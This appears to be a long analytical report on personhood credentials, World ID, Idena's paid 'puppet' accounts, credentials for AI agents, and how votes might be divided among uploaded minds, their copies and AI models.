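The simplest method relies on records that a state already keeps. An applicant shows a passport or gives a tax number, and the issuer checks that nobody has used it before. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document. This method would exclude them. It also depends on the state, which could invent citizens or refuse papers to dissidents. Checking documents online is riskier than inspecting them in person, because AI tools can produce a realistic photograph of someone holding a driving licence.

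Biometric schemes measure the body instead. A device photographs the applicant's iris, software turns the image into a code, and the issuer compares that code with all earlier ones. This works for people without papers, but the comparison has to be extremely accurate. If 18 million people have enrolled and the issuer wants to turn away no more than one honest newcomer in 1,000, the software must not mistakenly match two different people more than about once in 18 billion comparisons. A leak would also be hard to repair, since people can't change their irises.

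In a web of trust, existing participants vouch for people they know. *Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, describes one such scheme, Proof of Humanity. Applicants submit a video and a deposit and need one member to vouch for them. Other members then have several days to challenge the application, and a successful challenger takes the deposit. Vouching is better at showing that someone exists than that she is unique. Ana's colleagues could vouch for her under one name and her climbing club under another, and neither group would notice unless they compared the names. The computer scientist Bryan Ford writes in *Technologizing Democracy or Democratizing Technology* that the trust networks built with the encryption tool PGP never caught on, even among technically skilled people. He doubts that the links on popular social networks express enough trust to replace them.

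His own proposal, the pseudonym party, needs neither vouchers nor stored records. People gather in an enclosed space, and the organisers shut the entrance at an agreed time and give each person one anonymous token on the way out. Other towns hold their parties at the same time, so nobody can collect two tokens. This meets Douceur's condition that a system test all identities at once, although it checks people's physical presence instead of testing their computers. But people who are ill, at work or far from a meeting place would miss out, and somebody would have to watch the organisers, who could hand out extra tokens.

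### One credential, many pseudonyms

Adler and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, describe what a "personhood credential" should do whichever of these methods an issuer uses. In their scheme, an issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can trace where she uses it.

Suppose a state issues credentials to everyone with a tax number. Ana enrols once and stores her credential on her phone. When she joins a discussion website, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The website can verify that she holds a valid credential and, if she permits it, that she hasn't used it there before, but it never receives the credential itself. Even if the state and the website pooled their records, they could not work out that the account was hers.

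The website still has to recognise her if she tries to sign up again. One way to arrange this is to calculate a pseudonym

p = F(k, s),

where k is a secret key in her credential, s is the website's name, and F is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The same key always gives the same pseudonym on the same website, so a second registration fails, and so does an attempt to return after a ban. On another website the key gives an unrelated pseudonym, so the two sites can't use it to connect her accounts.

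The limit applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single organisation can decide who gets to take part online. If a city accepted credentials from five of them, Ana could register five times, and the privacy protections would stop the city from noticing. This is tolerable if the aim is to prevent mass deception, since five accounts are far fewer than the millions behind the fake net neutrality comments, but her extra registrations could decide a close vote. To prevent this, the city would have to accept a single issuer, giving that issuer the power Adler and colleagues wanted to divide.

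They also want credentials to expire or require regular checks, because people may lend or sell them. They warn of "authentication farms", where people prove that they are human and then hand their accounts to bots. Some bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent per solution to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to exclude bots.

### World ID

The largest attempt to enrol people is World ID, run by World (formerly Worldcoin), a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. A spherical device called an Orb scans a person's irises, and World issues a credential if the scan matches no earlier one. World had more than three million participants at the end of 2023 and nearly 18 million in March 2026. The Block's *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026) reports World's own count of more than 18 million in October 2026, so enrolment appears to have slowed. Its members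 are about 0.2% of humanity.

Regulators in several countries have objected to how World collects data. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop scanning irises and to block the data it had already gathered. According to El HuffPost's *Worldcoin, el proyecto de Sam Altman que pagaba por escanear tu iris* (2026), the Bavarian authority, which handled the European case, found breaches of EU data protection law. World paused its Spanish operations again in 2026 while it looked for a lawful way to continue.

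Colombia went further. ENTER.CO's *SIC confirma el cierre de World Foundation en Colombia* reports that the country's regulator issued a final decision closing World's biometric operations there and requiring it to delete everything it had collected, with an independent body to certify the deletion. The regulator found that people had not given fully free and informed consent, partly because World paid them in cryptocurrency.

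World argued that the iris codes were no longer personal data because it encrypted them, split them up and stored the pieces on separate systems. The regulator replied that they remained personal data as long as the system could identify the person. World probably couldn't satisfy this test and still detect duplicates, because the system as a whole must recognise people who return, even if no single server can. Deleting codes also makes duplicates harder to detect. If World erases a Colombian's code but leaves her credential working, she could enrol again abroad and hold two credentials.

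Privacy is easier to protect when people use their credentials than when they enrol. Biometric Update's *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* describes software that can prove, for example, that someone is old enough to enter a bar without her identity document leaving her phone.

World has also had trouble keeping credentials with the people they were issued to. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite reports from 2023 that sellers on Chinese websites were offering verified accounts from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. One report put the price at $30 each. Checking the user's identity each time a credential is used makes such sales harder. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents* describes an app that uses a phone's camera to compare the user with the encrypted record from the Orb. This can show that the right person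 is holding the phone, but someone may still be paying her to use it on their behalf.

### How Idena's participants became puppets

The best evidence about paid participants comes from Idena, a blockchain (a shared ledger that its members' computers maintain). It launched in August 2019 and aimed to give every person one vote and an equal income in its own currency. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman studied it up to May 2022. Nikulin founded Idena and Berman holds some of its currency, so those two had little reason to exaggerate its failure, although the failure helped justify a later redesign.

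Idena held an online version of Ford's gathering. Every one to three weeks, all participants logged in at the same time and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of pictures in two orders, only one of which formed a story. A few unusually quick people could manage two accounts, or very occasionally three. The puzzles kept bots out during the study period, but that is little evidence of whether they would stop today's AI systems.

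Idena also made it risky to buy an account. It locked a fifth of each account's earnings, which the owner could withdraw only by closing the account. Someone who sold her secret key, the code that controls an account, could therefore close the account straight after the sale, take the locked money and leave the buyer with nothing. This worked well enough that people who wanted more accounts began to rent the participants instead.

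Accounts earned $1.60 to $98 per round, with a median of $14, for at most half an hour's work. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate median wages at about $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. At those rates, an operator could pay an Indonesian participant 36 cents for half an hour and keep more than $13 of the median reward. The operator also gained an account with a real and unique human behind it. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team that he had found more than 500 people willing to take part this way.

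Puppeteering means controlling the accounts of real, separately verified people by paying or directing them. Some of Idena's puppets used altered software that hid their keys from them. Others could see their keys but apparently did not know what the keys were for. Idena added warnings to the puzzle pages, but these had little effect. Participants might be unable to read the warnings or have no reason to care, and an operator could replace anyone who did care.

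Idena's members saw little point in expelling the operators, who could return under new accounts. In March 2021, they instead allowed accounts to join openly declared pools. A pool needed only one computer instead of one per account, but it also had only one vote. By May 2022, most accounts belonged to pools.

| Type of account, May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
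| Independent | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| In pools of up to 15 | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| In larger pools | 61% | 70% | 2% |

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever contained more than 100 accounts. In each, they found accounts that acted at the same moment or in immediate succession, which suggested that one person held the keys. Earnings generally flowed to the operator and did not come back. Payments between pools showed that some had the same owner, which reduced the 31 pools to 23 entities. These made up less than 0.6% of the network's independent participants but controlled at least about 40% of its accounts and about 48% of its rewards. The three largest had about 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards.

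The ledger shows who controlled the accounts, but not what participants understood or agreed to. Some may have knowingly let an operator hold their keys, as people let a bank hold their money. Ohlhaver and colleagues consider this unlikely on such a scale, because they found no advertisements for the service and no customer complaints. Operators with about 14% of all accounts also admitted to paying participants, and an Egyptian operator shared a video of children taking part. The true extent of puppeteering may have been greater, since another 84 pools, with about a fifth of the accounts, went unexamined.

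The votes were better protected than the money. Because each pool had one vote, independent members could outvote the operators and change the rules in 2022. But the operators had formed pools voluntarily, giving up votes to collect rewards without the cost of running hundreds of computers. An operator who wanted to win a vote would have kept the accounts separate, or withdrawn them from the pool three rounds beforehand so that they regained their votes in time. Ohlhaver and colleagues saw nobody try this, so Idena's experience doesn't show that the rule would have stopped a political attack.

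A secret ballot would help only partly. If voters can't prove how they voted, a buyer can't be sure of getting what he paid for, but an operator who holds the keys and casts the votes himself doesn't need that proof. Cryptographers have designed a way to prove that whoever holds a key is free to use it as they like, but the operator could pass that test too.

### Credentials for AI agents

World's AgentKit, released in March 2026, also lets a verified person delegate her World ID to an AI agent, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. The agent can then prove that a unique human backs it without revealing who. TodayOnChain, a news summary site, adds that developers can link several agents to the same person, so a website can set limits per human instead of per agent. In October 2026, World began offering a version to banks, although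 Biometric Update's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* notes that no bank was among the named partners.

One researcher registered 500,000 agents on Moltbook, and a limit of this kind would have reduced them to a single participant. Adler and colleagues proposed something similar in 2024. In their example, a buyer on an auction site uses several invented bidders to make low offers, so that the seller underestimates what an item is worth. If the site could detect that all the bidders had one principal, the trick would fail, even if nobody knew the principal's name. A site could also suspend a principal whose agents caused harm, and she would be unable to return with new ones.

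But delegation could make puppeteering easier. Idena's operators had to bring their participants back every few weeks to solve puzzles. If someone can verify herself once and delegate her credential to a stranger's agent, the stranger won't need her again until the credential has to be renewed. To a website, the agent would look the same as one she had set up for herself.

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes a stricter limit for politics. Each citizen would have one AI agent that learned her values and voted on every bill for her, and she could overrule it or restrict what it decided. Lavi wants to make direct democracy practical, because few people have time to study all the legislation that affects them. The rule would also stop a citizen from gaining votes by copying her agent, though she could still run a thousand copies to read a long bill.

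Lavi does not explain how a state would enforce the limit, though the state would presumably need a credential like those above. She recognises that someone might manipulate the agents through the information they read, and suggests that citizens could choose their agents' sources. The company that supplies the agents might have even more influence. If half the citizens used agents built on one model, a small change to that model could move millions of votes, even though each agent belonged to a different real person.

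### When the voter has no body

All these schemes identify a person by their body or by records about it. Ana, as an upload, has no iris to scan and can't attend a pseudonym party. Adler and colleagues rely on the fact that AI systems can't pass as people offline, and an upload can't either. They use "person" to mean a human being and take no position on whether a future AI might be a person in the moral sense. Under their scheme, an upload like Ana couldn't enrol even if she had never copied herself, much as Newark's heartbeat rule would have denied her a vote.

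A city that wanted to include uploads could try to adapt the tests, but they would no longer reveal who was a copy. Four Anas could sit four puzzle tests at the same moment. A single upload running at ten times human speed might even pass as several people, because Idena's two minutes would feel like twenty, long enough for ten sets of puzzles. Ana's friends could honestly vouch for each of the four, since all four would remember them. Her passport would show that the state had recognised one Ana, but not which of the four it belonged to now. The state could register forks as it registers births, but only if it knew when they happened.

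Comparing the minds' files directly might work for an hour or so after a fork, but not once the copies had diverged.

### Inheriting a credential

Now suppose that Ana enrolled while she was still human and that her upload inherited the credential. If the file that engineers copy includes the secret key, all four Anas have it. Each then produces the same pseudonym, F(k, s), on the city's website, so the website treats them as one participant. A credential designed to stop one person from registering twice would also limit the lineage to a single account, without anyone having to count the copies. The copies would still have to decide how to divide the account's weight.

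This works only for copies who can't get new credentials. If the city later began to enrol uploads and had no record of forks, each Ana could apply as a newcomer. The person also has to receive the key before the fork. Otherwise, two copies could apply separately and receive different keys.

Control of the key would be a worse problem than it is for humans, because all four Anas can sign a ballot with it and the signature doesn't show which one did. Depending on the rules, the first copy to vote or the last to change the vote would decide it for the whole lineage. Any of them could also sell the key, and the others might not find out until the buyer used it.

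A human whose key is stolen can prove who she is to the issuer. World, for example, plans to let people return to an Orb for a new credential that replaces the old one. An upload can't do this, and security questions would be useless because every copy remembers the answers. If the human Ana survived the scan, her iris would still match the record. She could cancel the uploads' credential and take back the vote, even if she hadn't spoken to them for years. If the scan destroyed her body, nobody could pass the next check and the credential would expire.

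Ana could keep the key on a tamper-resistant chip that signs messages but never releases the key, so copying her mind wouldn't copy the key. If someone stole her file and ran 99 copies, the copies would remember being Ana but couldn't vote as her. If the key were in the file, the thief's copies still couldn't add to the lineage's single vote, but they could cast it before she did.

But the chip has to take instructions from somebody. If it obeys only the copy who owns it, the other three have no say. If it obeys a majority of the copies, it has the same weakness as Ana's assistant. Ana could avoid this by fixing each side's share before the first fork. Alternatively, the issuer could cancel her key at every fork and give each copy a new key that shows their common descent. Either arrangement would need a reliable record of which copy came from which.

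A lineage limited to one vote could also still rent verified humans, the method used on Idena. Suppose the ten lineages in the earlier example could no longer gain by copying themselves but could rent verified humans for 14 each, about what an Idena account earned in a typical round. With the money it previously spent on running 900 copies, each lineage would rent about 6,400 people, and every account would belong to a real and unique person.

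## Should one share of influence belong to the whole lineage?

Ana's inherited credential limited her lineage to one account only because every copy carried the same secret key. Per-lineage weighting would give the lineage one unit of influence whatever happened to its keys, and a copy who applied as a newcomer would get part of that unit instead of a new one.

### Dividing a vote at every copying

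In 2013, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked LessWrong readers how democracy could work among uploads. In the discussion, titled *Ideas wanted*, one commenter proposed that everyone start with one vote and that anyone who made a copy divide her voting power with it, so the total number of votes would never change. The commenter added that if copies start out with the political opinions of the person they came from, the balance of opinion shifts only when somebody changes their mind. In a later example from Shulman and Bostrom, a creator likewise shares her vote with her duplicates.

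Suppose Ana again faces nine opponents and makes nine new copies. The ten Anas share one vote, so her side still loses by nine votes to one. In the earlier race between ten lineages, each ran 900 copies to defend influence worth 100,000 and kept 10,000 after paying for them. If each lineage's total influence were fixed, each could run a single mind and keep nearly all of the 100,000. Ana's 2,000 accountants, who made up a fifth of the people the city consulted, would count as one resident among 8,001.

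Someone else in the discussion worried that people would copy themselves just before an election and merge afterwards. This would also gain them nothing, because the merged mind would only get back the fractions of its share that it had given to its copies.

Unequal votes are already common outside ordinary elections. Plurality cites companies, where each share carries a vote, and federal bodies that weight their members' votes by population. Those weights depend on ownership or size, whereas a copy's weight would depend on descent.

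The commenter applied the rule to copies "electronic or flesh". The discussion had compared copies with children, so the rule may have covered ordinary parents too. If it did, each member of a family with two parents and two children would have half a vote, while a childless couple would keep a full vote each. The total weight of the electorate could never grow.

### Hanson on clans and speed

Hanson calls a lineage a clan. In *The Age of Em*, he expects uploads to trust their clans more than people today trust their families, and expects clans to act as units in politics, finance and legal liability. He thinks giving every upload one vote would work badly, but weighting votes by speed might be feasible.

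If each copy gets one vote, a lineage can gain votes by running more copies slowly, because slow copies need less hardware. Making each copy's vote proportional to its speed removes this advantage, because the same hardware then has the same total weight however many copies share it.

Under speed-weighted voting, a lineage can still gain influence by buying more hardware. A commenter in *Ideas wanted* objected that this kind of voting gives the rich more power if uploads can buy speed. Hanson accepts that it would also require intrusive monitoring, presumably because an upload could speed up only for election day.

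A fixed share for each lineage avoids both problems, but it would take nearly all political power away from the uploads in Hanson's forecast. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. If each had a billion members, a trillion uploads would share 1,000 votes, while eight billion living humans would have one vote each. Those clans might then seek influence in other ways. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities, with high lobbying costs, and limiting each clan's vote would not stop clans from bargaining with each other.

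### One share per original human

Roger Dearnaley proposed a broader rule in *3. Uploading* (2023). Each original biological human would have one vote, one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth, which all later copies would share. An upload would inherit all three if the scan destroyed the body, and would share them with the original human and any other uploads if the body survived.

Dearnaley argues that uploads would have human desires and would resent being second-class citizens, so a society should either give them rights or prevent uploading. But the number of uploads has no natural limit. Counting the bodies they came from, rather than each upload, gives a definite number and, he believes, suits people's sense of fairness.

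*The unit of moral worth* extends the rule to AI systems that add up welfare without holding a vote. Such a system would give Ana's whole lineage the weight of one person, so she couldn't get more of its help by copying herself. This conflicts with Bostrom and Shulman's view that two runs of a mind contain twice as much experience as one.

Rights and resources are harder to divide than votes. A commenter in *Ideas wanted* suggested severely punishing illegal copying by transferring all the maker's rights and property to the copy. Others replied that a copy and its original have an equal claim to being the original, and that someone who made 100 copies might leave each with too little to survive on. Each copy could still use a hundredth of a vote, but a hundredth of a minimum income may not pay for the hardware it runs on.

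A lineage can also look rich while its individual copies are poor, because a million badly paid workers can have a large total income. Hanson once suggested taxing uploads and copies to compensate people who lost out, and noted that this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich if each copy were counted separately. An AI that counted only lineages might treat a million people who could barely pay for their hardware as one wealthy family.

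### Gaining shares through births

Dearnaley's rule stops Ana from gaining shares by copying herself, but her lineage's allies could still gain them by having children. In Dearnaley and Herd's *After Alignment*, a written dialogue, Seth Herd objects that whoever reproduces fastest would still control the future. He also doubts that two uploads who had lived apart for a thousand years should share one vote. Dearnaley accepts that his rule is only a partial solution and would fail if it became cheap enough to clone people, or to have many babies and upload them.

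Raising a child is an expensive way to get a vote. In the example with ten equal lineages, a second share would raise one lineage's influence from 10% to about 18%. That increase would be worth about 82,000, so raising a child purely to gain influence wouldn't pay if it cost more than that. Children can also disagree with their parents, which is the reason Dearnaley gives for not worrying much about Quiverfull, an American religious movement that encourages large families.

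Dearnaley also means the rule to discourage copying, and says that anyone who dislikes splitting her vote can choose not to copy herself. But the mind makes that choice before the fork, and the new copies can't undo it. In a comment under his original essay, Dearnaley argued that an advanced society can't risk having even a small number of very disaffected people with the skill to cause massive damage. He was defending equality, but the same argument counts against his rule if the rule leaves a billion skilled uploads with a billionth of a vote each.

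### Three ways to use one share

Dearnaley leaves open how the copies would split or assign their vote. The comparison below and the derivations about forks and deletion after it are original to this report.

One copy could hold the whole share, the copies could vote among themselves and cast the whole share together, or each copy could hold a fraction. Suppose the Anas disagree about the city's building plan as they did about the house. The Ana who wanted to sell and her two new copies support the plan, and the remaining Ana opposes it.

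| How the lineage uses its share | For the plan | Against the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The opposing Ana holds it | 0 | 1 |
| The copies cast it as a bloc by majority | 1 | 0 |
| Every living copy has an equal fraction | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| The copies divide it at each fork | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each row adds up to one vote, so all four arrangements protect other lineages from Ana's copying. They differ in how well they protect the Anas from each other.

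If one copy holds the share, neither side gains by making more minds, and the city only needs to know who the holder is. But the rest of the lineage has no vote, and a holder who has changed a lot may no longer represent any of them. Ana could at least make the choice of holder fair by agreeing to a lottery before the first fork, when both future copies would have the same chance of winning.

A bloc suits copies who nearly always agree. Hanson expects clans to discourage their members from arguing or competing, which would make a bloc easier to organise. When the copies disagree, the majority decides the lineage's whole vote. If a lineage of 1,000 split 501 to 499, adding three copies to the smaller side would reverse that vote.

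Splitting the share equally among copies gives the minority some say, but it also rewards copying within the lineage. If one side has m copies and the other has n, the first controls m/(m + n) of the share, as in the Tullock contest. The two Anas who each ran 50 copies to win a larger part of 20,000 would have the same reason to do so here, even though their combined weight would not change.

Dividing the share at each fork removes that reason. The first fork gave each Ana half a share. When the Ana who wanted to sell made two more copies, she divided her half into three sixths, and the other Ana still had her half. In general, if the forks in a copy's past produced b₁, b₂, and so on up to bₙ minds, counting the original each time, the copy's weight is

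1/(b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ).

The weights of a copy's descendants always add up to the weight she had before she forked, so forking can't reduce the weight of anyone who doesn't descend from her.

Copying even becomes risky for her. If one of the two new copies decides to keep the house, support for the sale falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

### Why the order of forks matters

If Ana forks into three minds at once, each gets a third of the share. If she forks into two and one of those then forks into two, they get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The three final minds might be almost identical in both cases, especially if the second fork comes a minute after the first.

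The difference grows quickly with the number of copies. Someone who needs ten new copies and makes them all at once keeps 1/11 of her share. If she makes them one at a time, she halves her share ten times and keeps 1/1,024 of it, while the first copy she made still has 1/2. She would therefore make copies in batches, even when she didn't yet need all of them.

The rule could treat forks that happen close together as a single fork. But if it grouped forks within a month of each other, the Ana who wanted to sell could copy herself before the month was over and get 3/4 of the share, since the Anas disagreed within weeks. The period would have to be too short for copies to develop a disagreement worth fighting over. It would also have to be measured in the time the copies experience, because an upload running at a thousand times human speed lives through nearly three years in a day.

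Another solution is to let the mind who is about to fork choose the fractions. Ana could keep 99% of her share and give 1% to an assistant who would run for an afternoon, or plan ten future copies and reserve an equal part for each. Outsiders would have no reason to object, because the total would stay the same. But someone could make many long-lived copies with no say at all, so the law might allow this only for copies who will run briefly.

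### Who gets a deleted copy's share

If copies are temporary, we must also decide what happens to a share when its holder stops running. Hanson expects uploads to do most of their work through "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by the end of it. Suppose Ana starts with one vote, gives half her remaining share to a new spur each working day, and loses that half when the spur ends. She has less than a thousandth of a vote after ten working days and less than a millionth after twenty.

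She would avoid this if a deleted copy's share returned to the survivors. But then one of two Anas could raise her weight from 1/2 to 1 by deleting the other. That would give her a strong motive, and she might have unusually good access, since she would remember where they both kept their files and which passwords they used before the fork.

Which survivors inherit also matters. After the second fork, the three Anas who want to sell have 1/6 each. If one of them ended voluntarily and her sixth were split equally among the three remaining Anas, the side that wants to sell would fall from 1/2 to 4/9. Passing her share to her nearest relatives instead would keep that side at 1/2. But if the last copy on one side ended, the other side would inherit everything.

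If the share lapses instead, other lineages gain. Suppose there are ten lineages with one vote each, and someone deletes a copy of Ana who holds half a vote. Her lineage's influence falls from 10% to 5.3%, and each of the others rises from 10% to 10.5%. Each rival gains little, but a rival who could delete thousands of minds in a single attack on a data centre might find the attack worthwhile.

Letting the share lapse wouldn't protect the Ana who opposes the sale either. If she disappeared, half a share would support selling and none would oppose it. The assistant could prevent this by requiring support from more than half of the lineage's original share, including any part that had lapsed. The surviving side would still have exactly half, so it couldn't approve the sale alone.

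Backups offer a better defence. Hanson estimates that uploads could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their experience. If someone deleted an Ana against her will, the city could hold her share, restore her from the archive and let her vote again. The attacker would gain only until she was restored, unless he also destroyed the archives. A copy who had agreed to end could return her share to whoever had given it to her. The city would still need to check that she had really agreed, and had done so recently enough to know what she was giving up.

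### Keeping a record of descent

Any version of per-lineage weighting requires officials to know which minds belong to the same lineage. Splitting the share equally among living copies also requires a count of them, and dividing it at each fork requires a full family tree. Hanson expects uploads to want reliable records of their copy history for their own purposes, so a city might be able to use existing records.

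A false record could undo the protection completely. If one of the Anas who want to sell claims that she descends from the Ana who wants to keep the house, and the registrar believes her, she takes half of that Ana's 1/2 share. The side that wants to sell then has 3/4, the same as it would have had with equal fractions. A copy who convinced the registrar that she had no relatives would do even better, since she would get a whole new vote.

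The registrar could reduce this risk by accepting a fork only if, before dividing, the mind had signed a statement of how many copies she would make. Each copy would then receive her own key. A false claim of descent from the other Ana would fail without her signature, although someone could still obtain it by threats or theft.

Copies made secretly or before the register existed would have no such statement. If the registrar gave them equal fractions by default, whichever side had more copies would benefit from losing the records. Saved states could help reconstruct the missing forks. Hanson suggests that courts could use archived copies to learn what an upload had known and intended. The same archives might also show the last memory that two copies shared, which would indicate how recently they split. Copies who had edited their memories could still confuse the evidence.

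### What Ana's assistant should do

If Ana's assistant divides her share at each fork, half goes to selling the house and half to keeping it. The assistant shouldn't sell on a tie. It should carry on with anything both sides want, such as paying the property tax and repairing the roof, and tell all four Anas that counting them again can't settle whether to sell.

But leaving things as they are gives the Ana who wants to keep the house everything she wants, so she has no reason to negotiate. The assistant should look for a settlement that gives both sides something. The Ana who wants to keep the house could buy out the other side's half, or they could rent it out for a year and split the income. If they can't agree by a deadline they were all told in advance, the assistant could toss a coin or refer the dispute to an arbitrator. A coin toss gives each side a chance equal to its share and no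 reason to make more copies.

A device that Hanson describes might help them first. Two spurs enter a sealed "safe", talk freely, and send out only one bit of information, such as yes or no. Suppose one Ana wants to sell because of a debt she is ashamed of. Each Ana could send a spur into the safe. The other Ana would learn whether her own spur had found the reason convincing, without learning what it was. She has more reason to trust that answer than a stranger's, because the spur was her until a few minutes earlier.

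The assistant should require more agreement before doing something it can't reverse. Suppose the Ana who wants to keep the house makes a copy, and that copy decides to sell. Support for the sale is now 3/4. A simple majority would be enough for a short lease, which will end anyway, but the assistant might require two-thirds of the original share for a sale. Requiring unanimity would let a copy with a thousandth of the share block everyone else indefinitely. The outvoted Ana should still receive her quarter of the proceeds. The assistant should also refuse to delete her, whatever the majority wants, because her relatives' shares in the house give them no authority over her life.

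If a thief runs a stolen copy of Ana, the copy will remember buying the house and may sincerely tell the assistant to sell it. The assistant shouldn't give her part of the lineage's share, because no Ana agreed to the fork. Otherwise, a thief could acquire half of someone's vote by copying them once. But the stolen copy is also a victim, and the assistant should treat her as someone in danger, for instance by reporting the theft and helping her get away from the thief. The city should decide whether she gets a vote of her own, perhaps one taken from the thief.

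An unrecorded copy is harder to handle because she might be stolen, secretly made by another Ana, or restored from a backup after an accident. The assistant could postpone the sale for a fixed period while it investigated. Meanwhile, it should follow the recorded copies on decisions it could reverse. If it suspended everything whenever an unknown Ana appeared, anyone with her file could paralyse her affairs by producing a new copy every month. If the newcomer turned out to be a restored Ana whose earlier run had ended, she should get her old share back.

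### One share for each AI model

Dearnaley's rule doesn't cover minds that never had a body. One suggestion is to give each distinct AI model that humans create one share, divided among all its instances and successors. An instance is a single running copy of the model, such as the one answering a particular user. A person who started ten agents from one model would then get no more weight than a person who started one. The person who suggested this thought it might be much too generous to AIs, but expected most people to think it unfair to give equal votes to entities that can copy themselves at will.

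Dividing a share equally among a model's instances would be awkward. If a million were running at noon and 100,000 at midnight, each would have ten times as much influence at midnight. Most would also be following instructions from a user who might already have a vote. It would be more practical to treat the model as a bloc and ask a sample of instances that had no instructions from users.

The incentive would then be to create models that counted as distinct instead of copying one model. A company could make 999 variants of a model, each with slightly different extra training, and claim 1,000 shares. A registrar might require a minimum difference between models, but a commenter in *Ideas wanted* warned that a similar requirement for uploads would be too easy to hack. As with the similarity discount, the company could meet the requirement by varying only traits that had nothing to do with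 the vote.

Tracing descent would work better for models that developers make by modifying an older one, since these inherit its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It would miss a model that a company had trained from scratch on an older model's answers. The two would share no parameters but might answer almost every question the same way. A registrar who looked for similar answers instead could wrongly class two competitors' models as relatives because both had learned from the same websites.

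If a new model inherits the share of the one it replaces, a company that dislikes an old model's opinions can retire it and train a successor with different ones. If the old model keeps half, somebody has to pay to keep it running. Models that anyone can download are even more vulnerable. If every modified version took an equal part of the share, 999 strangers could each make one and leave the original with a thousandth. A version should therefore draw on the share only if whoever is responsible for the original has registered it as a successor.

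Dearnaley would not give shares to fully aligned AIs, which want only what is good for humans. In his dialogue with Herd, he says he once planned to give AIs more moral weight than humans, in proportion to the logarithm of their intelligence. He dropped the plan when he concluded that a fully aligned AI would not want any moral weight. For AIs of about human ability that do have their own interests, he suggests limiting their numbers, requiring them to hold diverse opinions, "or something". Herd replies that the "or something" seems critical and undeveloped.

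Requiring diverse opinions would give a lot of power to whoever set the requirement. Another commenter in *Ideas wanted* argued that if a government decides how an upload's copies must differ from the original so that they will vote differently, it might as well abolish voting and choose the policy itself.

A company shouldn't decide whether its own modified model is new, because each new model would bring it another share. An independent registrar could presume that a modified model belongs to an existing lineage unless its maker proves otherwise. For models trained from scratch, one proposed standard is that gaining a vote should never be much faster, cheaper or more predictable than raising a human child to voting age. Training a large model can cost far more than raising a child, but it takes much less than 18 years and gives the maker more control over the resulting opinions. A registrar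 who applied this standard would have to refuse most new models a share, or admit only a small quota each year. Existing voters would presumably set the quota, and each would lose a little influence with every model they admitted.

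## Is it unjust to give a copy less than a full say?

Dividing Ana's vote at each fork protects her neighbours, but it leaves each copy with only a fraction of a vote. Suppose one of the two copies made to settle the quarrel over the house leaves the city that same week. She teaches music, marries, changes her mind about politics and never speaks to the other Anas again. Twenty years later she has a sixth of a vote, while the human who moved in next door last month has a whole one. They pay the same taxes and obey the same laws. She could not have prevented this, because the decision to copy came before she existed.

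That last point is open to dispute, since she remembers making the decision herself. If memory and character make her the same person as the mind before the fork, she chose the copying and now bears the consequences. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances of an AI might share rights and responsibilities, much as a person answers for what she did years ago. They note that two instances may be more alike than distant parts of one human life. But this no longer describes the Anas, who have each had twenty years of separate experience. Most democracies also don't let a citizen sign away her vote for life, even if she clearly wants to.

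*Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) places the split much earlier. In its example, a replication turns Bob into two conscious people, who then take part in identical experiments, except that one sees a 0 and the other a 1. Even this difference should subtly affect their later moods and behaviour. According to the paper, the plainest description is that there was one person before and there are now two. On this view, the second Ana had a claim of her own from the start, and the twenty years only make the objection easier to see.

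### Equal status and unequal treatment

The two principles behind the test by human analogy support her. Bostrom and Shulman call them substrate and ontogeny non-discrimination. Under these principles, two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they run on or how they came to exist. Ana therefore matters as much after uploading as she would have in her old body, and a copy matters as much as the mind she was copied from.

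The main purpose of the principles is to keep digital minds from becoming "an abused subordinate caste". But Bostrom and Shulman add that equal moral status doesn't require equal treatment in every respect, and that a workable political settlement may mean limiting how far the principles apply. Most of their examples of justified unequal treatment don't help with the question of voting.

A copy has as much at stake in a new law as her neighbour has. Her case is unlike that of an older patient, whom a hospital may treat after a younger one because she has fewer years to gain. A state might favour its own members, as parents may put their own children first. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a preference for people with close social ties would not exclude digital minds who already work as administrators or personal assistants. A copy who has lived in a town for twenty years is also one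 of its members. A promise Ana made before the fork to accept a smaller vote could justify giving her copy one, but that again means signing away a vote for life.

The remaining reason is that full votes would reward people for making copies. This is a good reason to withhold full votes from a thousand copies that someone makes just before an election. But it concerns the danger to other people and doesn't weaken the copy's own claim to a full vote. It also becomes a weaker reason as time passes after the election and the copy builds a life that has nothing to do with it.

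Some theories tie equality to citizenship more directly. *Artificial Persons* (2026) examines the philosopher John Rawls's view of the person in politics. Rawls based the freedom and equality of citizens on two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue an idea of a good life. He didn't intend them to explain why animals matter, so a being can have moral status without being a citizen in this sense. A very simple digital mind might be in that position, but Ana's copy has both powers as fully as the man next door, so she has the same basis for equal citizenship.

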